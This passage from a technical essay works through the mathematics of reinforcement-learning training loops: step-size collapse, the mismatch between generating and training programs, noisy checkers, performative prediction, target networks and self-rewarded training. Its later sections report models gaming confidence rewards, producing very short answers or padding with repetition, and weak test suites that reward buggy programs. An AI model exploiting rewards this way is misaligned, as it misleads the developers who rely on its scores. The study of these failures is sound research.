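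### What the argument assumes

The argument that a fixed reward keeps training on course requires four conditions:

- The score depends only on the prompt and the output.
- The mix of prompts stays the same.
- The model sometimes samples a correct answer.
- Each update raises $F$, at least approximately.

Because $F$ uses the *expected* reward, a checker that makes random errors still defines a fixed objective as long as its error rates for each output stay constant during training. For example, if a slow network makes a test fail one time in ten, the expected reward for a good program is 0.9 instead of 1 in every round.

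The mix of prompts matters because $F$ is an average over them. If harder questions replace easier ones, the average can fall even while the model improves on every question. When a model writes its own problems, training changes the mix. Developers usually draw questions at random from a fixed collection, so each step tries to increase the same function, using a noisy estimate of it. Some methods filter the questions during training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops questions for which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Those answers have zero advantage, so dropping the questions doesn't reverse the direction of training on any question, though it can give the remaining ones more weight.

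A model must sample a correct answer to a question before it can learn from that question. In the two-answer example, multiplying odds of zero by $e$ leaves them at zero. Davis and Recht stress that if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will help. In theory, a small positive probability is enough, because the formulas use exact averages, but training uses samples. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of sixteen samples contains a correct answer about 1.6% of the time. At 0.01, it does so about 15% of the time. Training on other questions may raise the success rate on this one, because the model uses the same weights for all questions, but the fixed reward does not guarantee it.

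The remaining condition, that each update raises $F$, is the easiest to take for granted, but there is good evidence that it can fail.

### How training fails with a correct reward

Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, prove that training can fail even with a correct reward and a correct direction if the steps are too large. They track the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, on one question. A step of size $\eta$ changes the log-odds by $\eta\,\Delta\mu$, with an error of at most a constant times $\eta^2$, where $\Delta\mu$ measures how much more the step favours correct outputs than wrong ones on average. If the steps are small enough and $\Delta\mu$ is consistently positive, the failure rate shrinks exponentially. They also construct a case with steps that are too large, in which the success rate falls at every step until it reaches zero, even though $\Delta\mu$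 is always positive.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.5 and two wrong answers share the rest equally. Before rescaling, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the correct answer's probability by $e^{0.1\eta}$, one wrong answer's by $e^{\eta}$ and the other's by $e^{-\eta}$. On average the step favours the correct answer, since the effects on the wrong answers' log-probabilities cancel out. The correct answer's log-odds change by

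$$0.1\,\eta-\log\frac{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}}{2}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ this is about $+0.005$, a tiny improvement. With $\eta=1$ it is about $-0.33$, and the success rate drops from 0.50 to 0.42. One wrong answer gains more probability than the other loses, and the difference grows with the square of the step. Suk and Duan think real models face this danger because there are many wrong answers and often only a few right ones.

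Their analysis also implies that steps should shrink as answers get longer, which may explain why dividing by answer length (as GRPO does) tends to stabilize training. Steps should also shrink in proportion to $1-p$ as the success rate $p$ approaches 1. GRPO's effective step shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its size relative to the safe limit grows tenfold as the success rate rises from 50% to 99%. Suk and Duan suggest this as a reason accuracy sometimes levels off below 100%. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on three datasets and found that accuracy rose with accumulated progress in the right direction roughly as predicted. Those runs test the theory's predictions about convergence, but the collapse to zero has been shown only in a mathematical construction.

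Researchers have measured collapses under gold rewards, and one cause is a numerical mismatch between two programs. Large training systems use one program to generate outputs quickly and another to compute the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a case in which the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

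To isolate the effect, this study built a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. It then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with REINFORCE, once with the matched program and once with vLLM, a standard generating program. The vLLM run improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Both runs used the same reward, so a change in the target cannot explain the difference.

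GRPO was vulnerable too. It compares each token's new probability with its old one, which can come from either the training program or vLLM. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the matched system's training reward stayed around 0.93. When the training program recomputed the old probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. Taking the old probabilities from vLLM avoided that collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

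In terms of $F$, the same weights now define two policies. The gradient step improves the training program's policy, while the rewards and the final performance come from the generating program's. The study checked this by measuring token probabilities after each of the first 10 updates on GSM8K. With vLLM, 17.3% of the token probabilities had moved in the opposite direction to the one implied by their advantage, compared with none in the matched system. Monitoring the KL divergence would not necessarily have given early warning. When the training program recomputed the old probabilities, the KL estimates stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

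*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) argues that because the training and generating policies differ, an update that improves the training policy may not be worth using for generation, so it makes sense to decide whether to accept it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, instead correct the update itself. They weight each token by the ratio of the probabilities the two programs assign it, but cap the ratio when those probabilities differ too much. The cap introduces some bias but prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating the update.

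There is some disagreement about whether rounding is the real problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows along with gradient noise during training, and so is not a static numerical flaw. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate, which shrinks the steps, when answers suddenly get longer, which it found to be an early sign of trouble. This stabilized training and also reduced the mismatch between the two programs. The matched-program experiment is still strong evidence that the mismatch can start a collapse. Both findings would make sense if the mismatch corrupts the direction of each step and large steps turn that corruption into lasting damage.

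Optimization can also fail through entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out the model's outputs are, and some fall is expected when training succeeds. In the two-answer example under the gold reward, it goes from 0.67 to 0.25 in three rounds. Training fails if the model stops trying alternatives before it has found the correct answer, because every sample is then wrong and the question no longer contributes to training. He and colleagues compared the two rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that entropy fell faster under majority voting than under gold answers. Entropy also falls faster under the vote in the two-answer example, reaching 0.14, because the vote starts by reinforcing an answer that is already the favourite. This suggests that gold answers slow the loss of variety, but nothing in $F$ rewards keeping variety, so a fixed target does not prevent the model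 from losing it too soon.

### Are checkers better because they are fixed, or because they are less noisy?

Checkers differ from self-judgement in noise as well as in being fixed. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, attributes their success to low noise. He points to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and notes that the rules of Go provide a noiseless verdict, which open-ended tasks lack.

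His argument starts from the ideal update $g^*$, the gradient of the true score. The actual update is

$$\hat g=\rho\,g^*+\xi_G+\xi_V+b,$$

where $\rho$ measures how well the scorer agrees with the true score, $\xi_G$ is noise from sampling outputs, $\xi_V$ is noise from scoring them, and $b$ is a systematic error. Chojecki assumes that $b$ is negligible and that both kinds of noise average out to zero. A step of size $\eta$ then improves the true score by about $\eta\rho\|g^*\|^2$. It also has a cost, because the slope changes along the way. The cost is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 L$ times the average squared length of the update, where $L$ bounds how sharply the score curves. The improvement exceeds the cost if

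$$\rho>\frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2+\frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_G}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_V}\right).$$

The two signal-to-noise ratios compare the squared length of $g^*$ with the variance of each kind of noise.

Suppose $\rho=1$, $\eta L=0.1$ and the sampling noise has ten times the variance of the signal, so $\mathrm{SNR}_G=0.1$. With a noiseless checker, the right-hand side is $0.05\times(1+10)=0.55$, and the condition holds. If scoring is as noisy as sampling, the right-hand side is $0.05\times(1+10+10)=1.05$, and the condition fails. Chojecki calls this the "Hallucination Barrier". It affects models that check their own answers, because their judgements are about as noisy as their answers. He therefore advises developers to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator.

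The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop can fail it without the model getting worse. Smaller steps also make the condition easier to meet. Halving $\eta$ in the example lowers the right-hand side to about 0.53, and the self-judging loop then meets the condition. This fits the finding in *Beyond Precision* that a lower learning rate can rescue a noisy run.

Low noise falls well short of a complete explanation because self-judgement is often consistently wrong rather than randomly wrong. The large-sample vote in the two-answer example has practically no noise, since repeating it gives the same winner, yet it drives the correct answer from 0.40 to 0.03. Its updates point in exactly the wrong direction, so $\rho$ is negative. Averaging over more votes would reduce the noise and make the wrong result more certain. Chojecki's derivation of the barrier leaves out this kind of failure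 because it assumes that $\rho$ is close to 1 for a model that judges itself.

The opposite case is a fixed scorer with a lot of noise. Suppose a checker has the right answer but randomly gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time. The expected reward is 0.7 for the correct answer and 0.3 for the wrong one. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the correct answer by $e^{0.4}$ rather than $e$, and over three rounds its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.69. Training takes two and a half times as many rounds but converges to the same result.

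*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops a general theory of such errors. Let TPR be the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. What matters is the difference,

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR},$$

which is 0.4 in the example. If $J$ is positive, training drives out the wrong answers, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. At $J=0$ there is no systematic push either way, and below zero the wrong answers take over. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains why only the difference counts: GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes whatever reward correct and wrong outputs receive in common.

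This theory suggests that low noise affects speed, while the direction of the errors determines the outcome. The results of Shafayat and colleagues support this, because stored votes made training steadier than live votes did, although both came from the same kind of imperfect judge. Noise can still cause problems in practice. Chojecki's inequality assumes finite steps, and if a noisy signal requires steps ten times smaller, a loop that would eventually succeed may need too much compute to run.

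The two explanations are also less separate than they seem. Chojecki measures noise as deviation from the gradient of a true score, which comes from an outside set of tasks with its own scoring rules. His account therefore includes a fixed standard, and a target that drifts away from it would appear as a falling $\rho$. He allows for this with a separate limit on long-run progress when optimizing a proxy reduces $\rho$.

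Evidence from real checkers supports the importance of $J$ but also shows its limits. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained on weak test suites that accepted some faulty programs but still separated right from wrong on average. As the theory predicts for a positive $J$, the wrong programs did not multiply in any of its three families of runs. The theory also predicts that their share of the reward should eventually vanish, but it drifted downward in only one family and stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up twice as long. The errors were also systematic. In one run, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks identifiable in advance without running anything. A positive average $J$ can therefore hide tasks on which the tests reward the same bug every time.

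## How much dependence on the model a loop can bear

Many targets depend partly on the model, although the argument for checkers treats this dependence as all or nothing. For example, how long a visitor watches a recommended video depends partly on how good the video is and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, and the platform displays videos more prominently if its model predicted a long watch time. A loop like this can tolerate a lot of influence from the model, but not every kind of influence.

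*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main theory of such loops and the idea of performative stability. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it gives rise to leaves it unchanged. The models in this theory minimize a *loss*, a measure of prediction error, instead of maximizing a reward, but in both cases the model affects its target, and the next round of training fits the model to the changed target.

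### When retraining settles

Retraining finds the weights with the lowest average loss on $D(\theta_t)$, the data that result from using the current model, puts them into use, and repeats:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Whether this converges depends on three constants:

- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits the model's influence. If the weights move by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$. The unit for distributions is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other.
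- The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data change. (Perdomo and colleagues apply the same limit to changes in the weights.)
- The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the weights change. A large $\gamma$ means a steep bowl with a sharply defined bottom.

The theorem is that retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting point if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) version, from a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

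The proof compares two models whose weights differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$, changing its slope by $\varepsilon\beta$ moves its minimum by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When that number is below 1, retraining brings the two models closer together, so repeated retraining leads to the same model from every starting point. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the factor is 0.4, and ten rounds leave at most about 0.01% of the original distance.

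Stable points often exist far beyond this threshold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to the 1950s, when Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. At least one such forecast exists if the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and responds continuously to the forecast.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that almost as soon as $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, finding such a point becomes as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. This holds even for a squared loss and data that respond linearly to the weights, as long as the weights must stay within a box. The result concerns the worst case, so the problem may still be easy for a particular loop above the threshold,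 but no efficient method is likely to work for every loop.

If the data respond to the model in jumps, there may be no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a single number between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a real case with a similar jump. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate is much higher just below the cutoff than just above it.

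Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. Their result applies to any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If the developer picks at random among all the models the algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however strongly the models influence the data. In the alternating example, retraining on all past data, not just the latest, brings the predictions close to one half, which is also the best possible prediction. But stability is a weak guarantee here, because it means only that no other model would have done better on the data the mixture produced, and those data may have drifted far from what anyone wanted.

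### Why the best model may not be stable

The bank model that helped cause the defaults it predicted was stable, but not necessarily the best. When each model is evaluated on the data it causes, a *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model estimates the probability of heads as $\frac12+\theta X$. The true probability is $\frac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so the prediction partly fulfils itself. Under squared loss, retraining sets the new $\theta$ to $\mu+\varepsilon\theta$. The stable point is therefore $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

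With $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the stable model predicts heads with probability 64% when $X=+1$, and the coin lands heads 64% of the time. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the coin lands heads only 67.5% of the time. Its average loss is still lower (0.225 against 0.230), because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. When a model can change its own data, its loss may be lower because it has made the world easier to predict rather than because it has learned more about it.

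Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability only requires retraining a model on the data it causes and seeing whether the same model comes back. Confirming that a model is optimal would require knowing what data every other model would cause. Stability is therefore a practical goal, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point give no reason to doubt the model.

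The distinction matters less when the model's influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between a stable point and an optimum is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data.

### A fixed signal and an echo

The $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$ condition puts a limit on the model's influence but ignores whatever else is in the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, starts from the other end and assumes that the target contains something the model cannot change. If the current model is $f$, the average outcome for input $x$ is

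$$\alpha f^*(x)+\beta f(x).$$

Here $f^*$ is the *stable signal*, such as the quality of a video, and $\alpha>0$ is its strength. The second term is an echo of the model's own prediction, and $\beta$ measures the model's influence on the data. It plays roughly the role that $\varepsilon$ played in the earlier theorem, but it can be negative. This $\beta$ is different from the $\beta$ in that theorem, which described the loss function, and from the KL coefficient.

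The developer retrains with squared loss plus a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction. This penalty is a form of *regularization*, which here just means a cost for large predictions. For a single input with average outcome $m$, the best prediction $a$ minimizes $(a-m)^2+\delta a^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a=m/(1+\delta)$, so each round of retraining produces

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

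A fixed point $f_\delta$ must satisfy $(1+\delta)f_\delta=\alpha f^*+\beta f_\delta$, which gives

$$f_\delta=\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*,\qquad f_{t+1}-f_\delta=\frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\,(f_t-f_\delta).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the gap to the fixed point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. The loop converges if this factor is between $-1$ and 1, however small $\alpha$ is. The results for $\alpha=0.1$ are as follows.

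| Echo $\beta$ | Penalty $\delta$ | Factor per round | Gap after ten rounds | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None (gone after one round) | $0.1f^*$ |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 35% of the original | $f^*$ |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 619% of the original | $-0.5f^*$, but the loop moves away from it |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11% of the original | $0.33f^*$ |

The second row is surprising because the loop corrects the model's mistakes even though nine tenths of each new outcome comes from the model's own predictions. Suppose two videos have qualities of 3 and 1, and the first model predicts 1 and 3. After one round the predictions are 1.2 and 2.8, which is still badly wrong. After seven rounds they are 2.04 and 1.96, so the better video is ahead, and they go on to converge to 3 and 1. Dependence on the model slows the correction but doesn't prevent it, because each video's quality contributes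 the same amount to its outcome in every round.

With $\beta=1.2$ and no penalty, the echo grows faster than the signal can correct it. In the video example, the predictions reach about 14 and 21 after ten rounds, and the worse video stays ahead. With a penalty of $\delta=0.5$, the predictions converge to $0.33f^*$, which ranks the videos correctly, but the outcomes they cause average $0.5f^*$. The predictions are therefore good enough for choosing which video to display, but not for forecasting how long people will watch it.

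Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization may remove the meaningful equilibria. In Hardt's model, extra regularization preserves the direction of the signal, provided the echo is equally strong everywhere.

A developer who doesn't know $\beta$ can work it out from two rounds of retraining. In the diverging case, the predictions for the better video are 1, 1.5 and 2.1. The increases are 0.5 and 0.6, and their ratio, $0.6/0.5=1.2$, is $\beta$. Subtracting the echo from the second prediction leaves $1.5-1.2\times1=0.3$, which is the video's stable signal, $\alpha f^*$. So the developer can recover what the model should have learned even when the loop diverges, provided there is enough data to average out the noise and the strengths don't change between rounds.

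When only the direction of the predictions matters, Hardt's alternative to the penalty is to rescale them to a fixed overall size after every round. Their direction then converges to that of $f^*$ for any positive $\beta$, unless they start out pointing in exactly the opposite direction. A stronger echo slows convergence.

None of these remedies works without a signal. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, the update is $f_{t+1}=f_t$, so every model is a stable point and the two videos keep their predictions of 1 and 3 forever. A penalty would only shrink both predictions toward zero. With $\beta=1$ and even a little signal, the loop has no stable point, but it does learn. With $\alpha=0.1$, the predictions rise by 0.3 and 0.1 per round, so the better video moves ahead in round 11, and both predictions grow without limit.

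### What slow updates can cure

A natural response to an unstable loop is to change the model less in each round. Suppose the new model moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way from the old one to the new target:

$$f_{t+1}=f_t+\eta\,(\alpha f^*+\beta f_t-f_t).$$

With no penalty, the fixed point is the same as before, but each round now multiplies the gap by

$$1-\eta(1-\beta).$$

Full retraining is the case $\eta=1$, where the factor is $\beta$.

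Slowing down works well if the model overreacts to its own effects, as in traffic forecasting, where a road predicted to be clear attracts drivers and fills up. If $\beta=-1.5$, full retraining flips the sign of the error and increases its size by 50% in every round. With $\eta=0.5$, each round multiplies the error by $1-0.5\times2.5=-0.25$, so the oscillation quickly dies out. For any $\beta$ below 1, a small enough $\eta$ makes the loop converge.

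For $\beta$ above 1, no positive $\eta$ stops the gap from growing, because $1-\eta(1-\beta)$ is greater than 1. With $\beta=1.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, the factor is 1.02, so ten slow rounds increase the gap by about 22%, while one full round increases it by 20%. Slow updates may give developers time to notice self-reinforcement, but they only delay it. Hardt's analysis of small gradient steps leads to the same condition, that $1+\delta-\beta$ must be positive, so a large enough penalty can stop self-reinforcement where a small step cannot.

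The theorem with $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ does not capture this distinction because $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move, not in which direction. A counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues shows how much direction can matter. A weight must stay between $-1$ and 1, the outcome is proportional to the weight, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the weight. The loss on the resulting data is lowest at $-1$ if the weight is positive and at 1 if it is negative. Full retraining therefore jumps between the ends of the range forever, however weak the feedback, while small gradient steps go straight to the stable point at 0.

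Slow updates also help when two predictions affect each other's targets in opposite directions. Suppose raising one prediction raises the target for a second, while raising the second lowers the target for the first, both with strength 1.2. Full retraining multiplies the size of the errors by 1.2 each round, so they spiral outward. With $\eta=0.5$, the factor is about 0.78, so they spiral inward.

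Small steps slow down loops that would have converged anyway. At $\beta=0.9$, full retraining leaves 35% of the gap after ten rounds, while $\eta=0.1$ leaves 90%. This agrees with a comparison in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey. When the model's influence is strong but still below the threshold, fitting each new dataset thoroughly before deploying reaches the stable point faster than deploying after every small step.

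### Target networks in Q-learning

Engineers used slow targets long before this theory existed. *Q-learning*, a reinforcement learning method, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. It trains each estimate toward a target equal to the immediate reward plus the best estimate for the next situation, with that estimate first multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best next estimate is 8, the target is $1+0.9\times8=8.2$. The reward comes from the environment and may be fixed, but the target still changes as the model learns, because it includes one of the model's own estimates.

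This is Hardt's model again, with the reward as the stable signal and the discount as the strength of the target's dependence on the program's own estimates. If an agent stays in one situation and receives a reward of 1 at every step, a discount of 0.9 gives a fixed point of $1/(1-0.9)=10$, which is the correct discounted total. If the program stores each estimate separately in a table, this dependence is never stronger than the discount, so full updates converge.

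A neural network doesn't keep its estimates separate. Raising one estimate can raise another that feeds back into the first one's target, and the combined echo can be stronger than the discount. Deep Q-learning therefore keeps a second copy of the network, the *target network*, and uses it to compute the targets. As Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, describes, there are two common designs. Deep Q-networks copy the main network into the target network only periodically, so the targets stay still for many steps. Deep deterministic policy gradient, a related algorithm, moves the target network a small fraction of the way toward the main one at each step. That fraction acts much like $\eta$, as long as the main network keeps up with its targets. (Some self-rewarded language models use slowly updated teachers in a similar way.)

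*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) attributes another advantage of holding the targets still to poor conditioning, which roughly means that some combinations of weights learn much faster than others. In a toy example, two weights, $u$ and $v$, both have the target $1.5(u-v)$, and the correct value of each is 0. Starting from $u=1$ and $v=0$, both targets are 1.5. If we hold them still until both weights have reached 1.5, the next targets are 0, and the loop is finished after two refreshes. If the targets instead move with the weights and $u$ learns ten times as fast as $v$, the growth of $u$ keeps raising its own target, and $v$ grows too slowly to cancel the increase. The weights then spiral outward however small the steps are.

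In 2019, *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* still called the convergence of Q-learning with target networks a largely open question, and analysed the simpler problem of estimating the value of a fixed policy. Fellows and colleagues proved convergence for nonlinear models under regularity conditions and with a well-tuned update frequency. For estimates that are linear in the weights, Lee compares updating the targets at every step with solving for the weights completely before each refresh. If the second procedure is stable in the worst case over all the ways the best action might change, then learning converges to the exact fixed point with any sufficiently long refresh period or any sufficiently slow moving average. Lee does not prove that stability improves steadily with the period, so an intermediate period may fail even if shorter and longer ones work. Without such conditions,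 the fixed point may not exist, or there may be several.

Target networks cannot stabilize a loop whose targets depend too strongly on the model. For example, suppose a model with a single weight $w$ estimates the value of one situation as $w$ and the next as $2w$, with no rewards and a discount of 0.9. If it trains only on the first situation, its target is $1.8w$. The correct value is 0, but $w$ grows by 80% each time the target network is refreshed. Refreshing less often only spaces out the jumps.

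### When feedback is uneven

Real feedback is rarely equally strong for every input. A platform might feature one video on its home page while visitors find another mostly through search. Hardt allows for this by letting $\beta$ depend on the input, which changes the fixed point to

$$f_\delta(x)=\frac{\alpha(x)f^*(x)}{1+\delta-\beta(x)}.$$

The loop converges as long as the strongest echo stays below $1+\delta$ in size, but it may now converge to the wrong ranking. Suppose the better video has quality 3 and an echo of 0.2, while the worse one has quality 1 and an echo of 0.9. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no penalty, the stable predictions are $0.3/0.8=0.375$ for the better video and $0.1/0.1=1$ for the worse one, so the worse video ranks higher from every starting point. Unlike in the two-answer majority vote in the previous section, the initial errors disappear completely, and the final error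 comes from the pattern of the feedback.

A penalty reduces the distortion because it makes the denominators more alike. In this example, the better video ranks first again with any $\delta$ above 0.25. At $\delta=1$ the predictions are about 0.17 and 0.09, which are in the right order but far too small. With limited data, such small differences would also be harder to tell from noise.

If the stable signal is a checker with a consistent bias, the loop converges to the bias just as reliably.

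The theorems also don't closely match language-model training, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, let alone strongly convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) narrows this gap with a different definition of sensitivity, which removes the need for convexity in the weights. It relies instead on convexity in the network's predictions, which most losses have. Farina and Perdomo need no limit on the model's influence, but they do need an algorithm with a no-regret guarantee, and their guarantees for standard methods such as gradient descent assume a convex loss.

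The feedback may not be linear either. Hardt's equations carry over exactly to a softmax model, which turns scores into probabilities over words, but only if the model's influence is linear in those scores. A majority vote over many samples is far from linear, because an answer's reward jumps from 0 to 1 when its probability passes that of its closest rival, and no finite sensitivity can describe this jump.

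### Mixing real and generated text

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on text from earlier models. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so there is no reward, but generated text is a clear case of a model-dependent target. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the training text comes from the current model and the rest is real. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of the next word in real text and $P_t$ the model's distribution in round $t$. A model that fits its training data perfectly reproduces the mixture, so

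$$P_{t+1}-P^*=\lambda\,(P_t-P^*).$$

If 90% of the text is generated, each round removes a tenth of the gap between the model and real text, and 35% of the gap is left after ten rounds, as in the video example. With no real text, the model stays where it is. The share of real text can shrink over time and the gap will still close, as long as the shares add up to infinity, as they do for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on but not for 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

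Developers usually keep old data instead of replacing it, and Hardt shows that this makes correction much slower. The current model already matches the whole pool of old text, so adding more of its output changes nothing. Only the new real text moves the next model, and it forms an ever smaller part of a growing pool. If each round adds $r$ units of real text and $g$ units of generated text, the gap after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $t^{-r/(r+g)}$. Suppose each round adds as much text as the original pool contained, and a tenth of the new text is real. Keeping the old data then leaves 81% of the gap after ten rounds and 52% after a thousand, whereas discarding it leaves 35% after ten. The slowdown matters only if the original pool was unrepresentative, since a model that starts at $P^*$ stays there.

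These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. With finite samples, a rare phrase can be missing from one round's generated text by chance, and a model trained only on that text may never produce it again. Hardt's equations for a loop without real text therefore show no change where an actual model could lose variety. The real text also has to cover every context. If the real text includes plenty of news articles but no legal contracts, then $\lambda$ is effectively 1 for contracts, and the model's mistakes about them persist however much news it is trained on.

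## Rewards from the model's own judgement

When a model grades its own answers, nothing in the reward comes from outside the model. This kind of training often raises accuracy for hundreds of steps, sometimes as fast as training on correct answers does, before accuracy collapses. Both the rise and the collapse need explaining, because in Hardt's terms there is no stable signal, so one would expect the model's mistakes to persist.

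### Agreement and confidence

Self-generated rewards measure either how often a model's answers agree or how confident the model is in each one. The main reward for agreement is the majority vote. If the model samples outputs $y_1,\dots,y_N$ for prompt $x$, and $a(y)$ is the final answer in output $y$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\Big[a(y)=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a(y_i)=a']\Big],$$

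where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Confidence rewards use the probabilities of individual tokens, so they need no short final answer to compare. Self-certainty is one of them, and *negative entropy* rewards nearly the same thing:

$$r_{\text{ent}}(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction for the next token. With two possible tokens, predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 at every step give a reward of −0.67, and predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33. The maximum is 0, which requires complete certainty about every token.

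He and colleagues also study two rewards that use only the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. One is the average of the log probabilities, which they call trajectory-level entropy. The other is the product of the probabilities, which is the probability of the whole output.

These formulas all reward confidence, but a model can exploit them in different ways. If every token has probability 0.9, the product of the probabilities is 0.35 for a ten-token output and 0.12 for a twenty-token one, so it favours short answers. The average log probability is the same at both lengths, but the model can raise it by adding predictable text. If the original tokens have probability 0.8 and the model adds an equally long stretch of repetition at 0.99, the average rises from −0.22 to −0.12.

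Training results support this. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems released with the DAPO algorithm, tuning the settings separately for each of five rewards. The product reward led to very short answers, and both entropy rewards led to repetition. Training with majority voting or self-certainty degraded more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

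### The sharpening theorem

To prove that majority voting drives the policy to its initial majority answer, He and colleagues track that answer's probability, $p_k$, from round to round. Let $\alpha=e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL weight. As in the two-answer example, a complete round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by $\alpha$, which raises its probability to

$$p_k^*=\frac{\alpha p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)p_k}.$$

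A real training step covers only a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance:

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\eta_k\,(p_k^*-p_k).$$

If the same answer wins every vote and $\eta_k$ never falls below some positive minimum, $p_k$ converges to 1. The model's reasoning can still vary, because the outputs that end in the majority answer keep their original probabilities relative to one another.

The theorem as stated requires only that $p_k$ increase in every round, which is too weak. With increases of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, a $p_k$ that starts at 0.5 would never exceed 0.7. The proof in the appendix relies on the minimum for $\eta_k$, which rules this out.

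The stated speed needs a much stronger assumption. According to the theorem, each round multiplies the remaining gap, $1-p_k$, by $e^{-1/\beta}$. The proof gets this figure only for $\eta_k=1$, when every update reaches the optimum. For a constant $\eta$, the factor late in training is

$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta}).$$

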